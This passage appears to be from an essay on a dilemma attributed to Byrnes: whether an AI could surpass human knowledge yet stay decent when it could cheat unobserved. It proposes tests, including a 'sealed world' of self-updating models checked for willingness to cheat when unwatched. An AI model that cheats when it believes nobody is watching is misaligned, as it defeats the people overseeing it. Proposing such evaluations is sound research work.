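To refute the whole dilemma, a single system would have to go far beyond human knowledge and also remain decent when it could gain by cheating unobserved. The mathematical discoveries are strong evidence for the first part, but nobody has published a comparable test of conduct on the models that made them. Byrnes could also object that any particular discovery didn't go far enough, so critics and supporters would need to agree in advance on how far is enough.

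Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be a good start, because a model that mastered the subject from textbooks in its prompt would contradict his claim about frozen weights. Researchers could also run a small version of the sealed world by cutting a group of models off from new human text for several weeks, letting them update their own weights, and comparing them with copies saved at the start. Byrnes's prediction would look much weaker if the later models could solve problems using concepts they had invented and were no more willing to cheat when they had good reason to think nobody would find out, and much stronger if they had become both more inventive and more willing to cheat.
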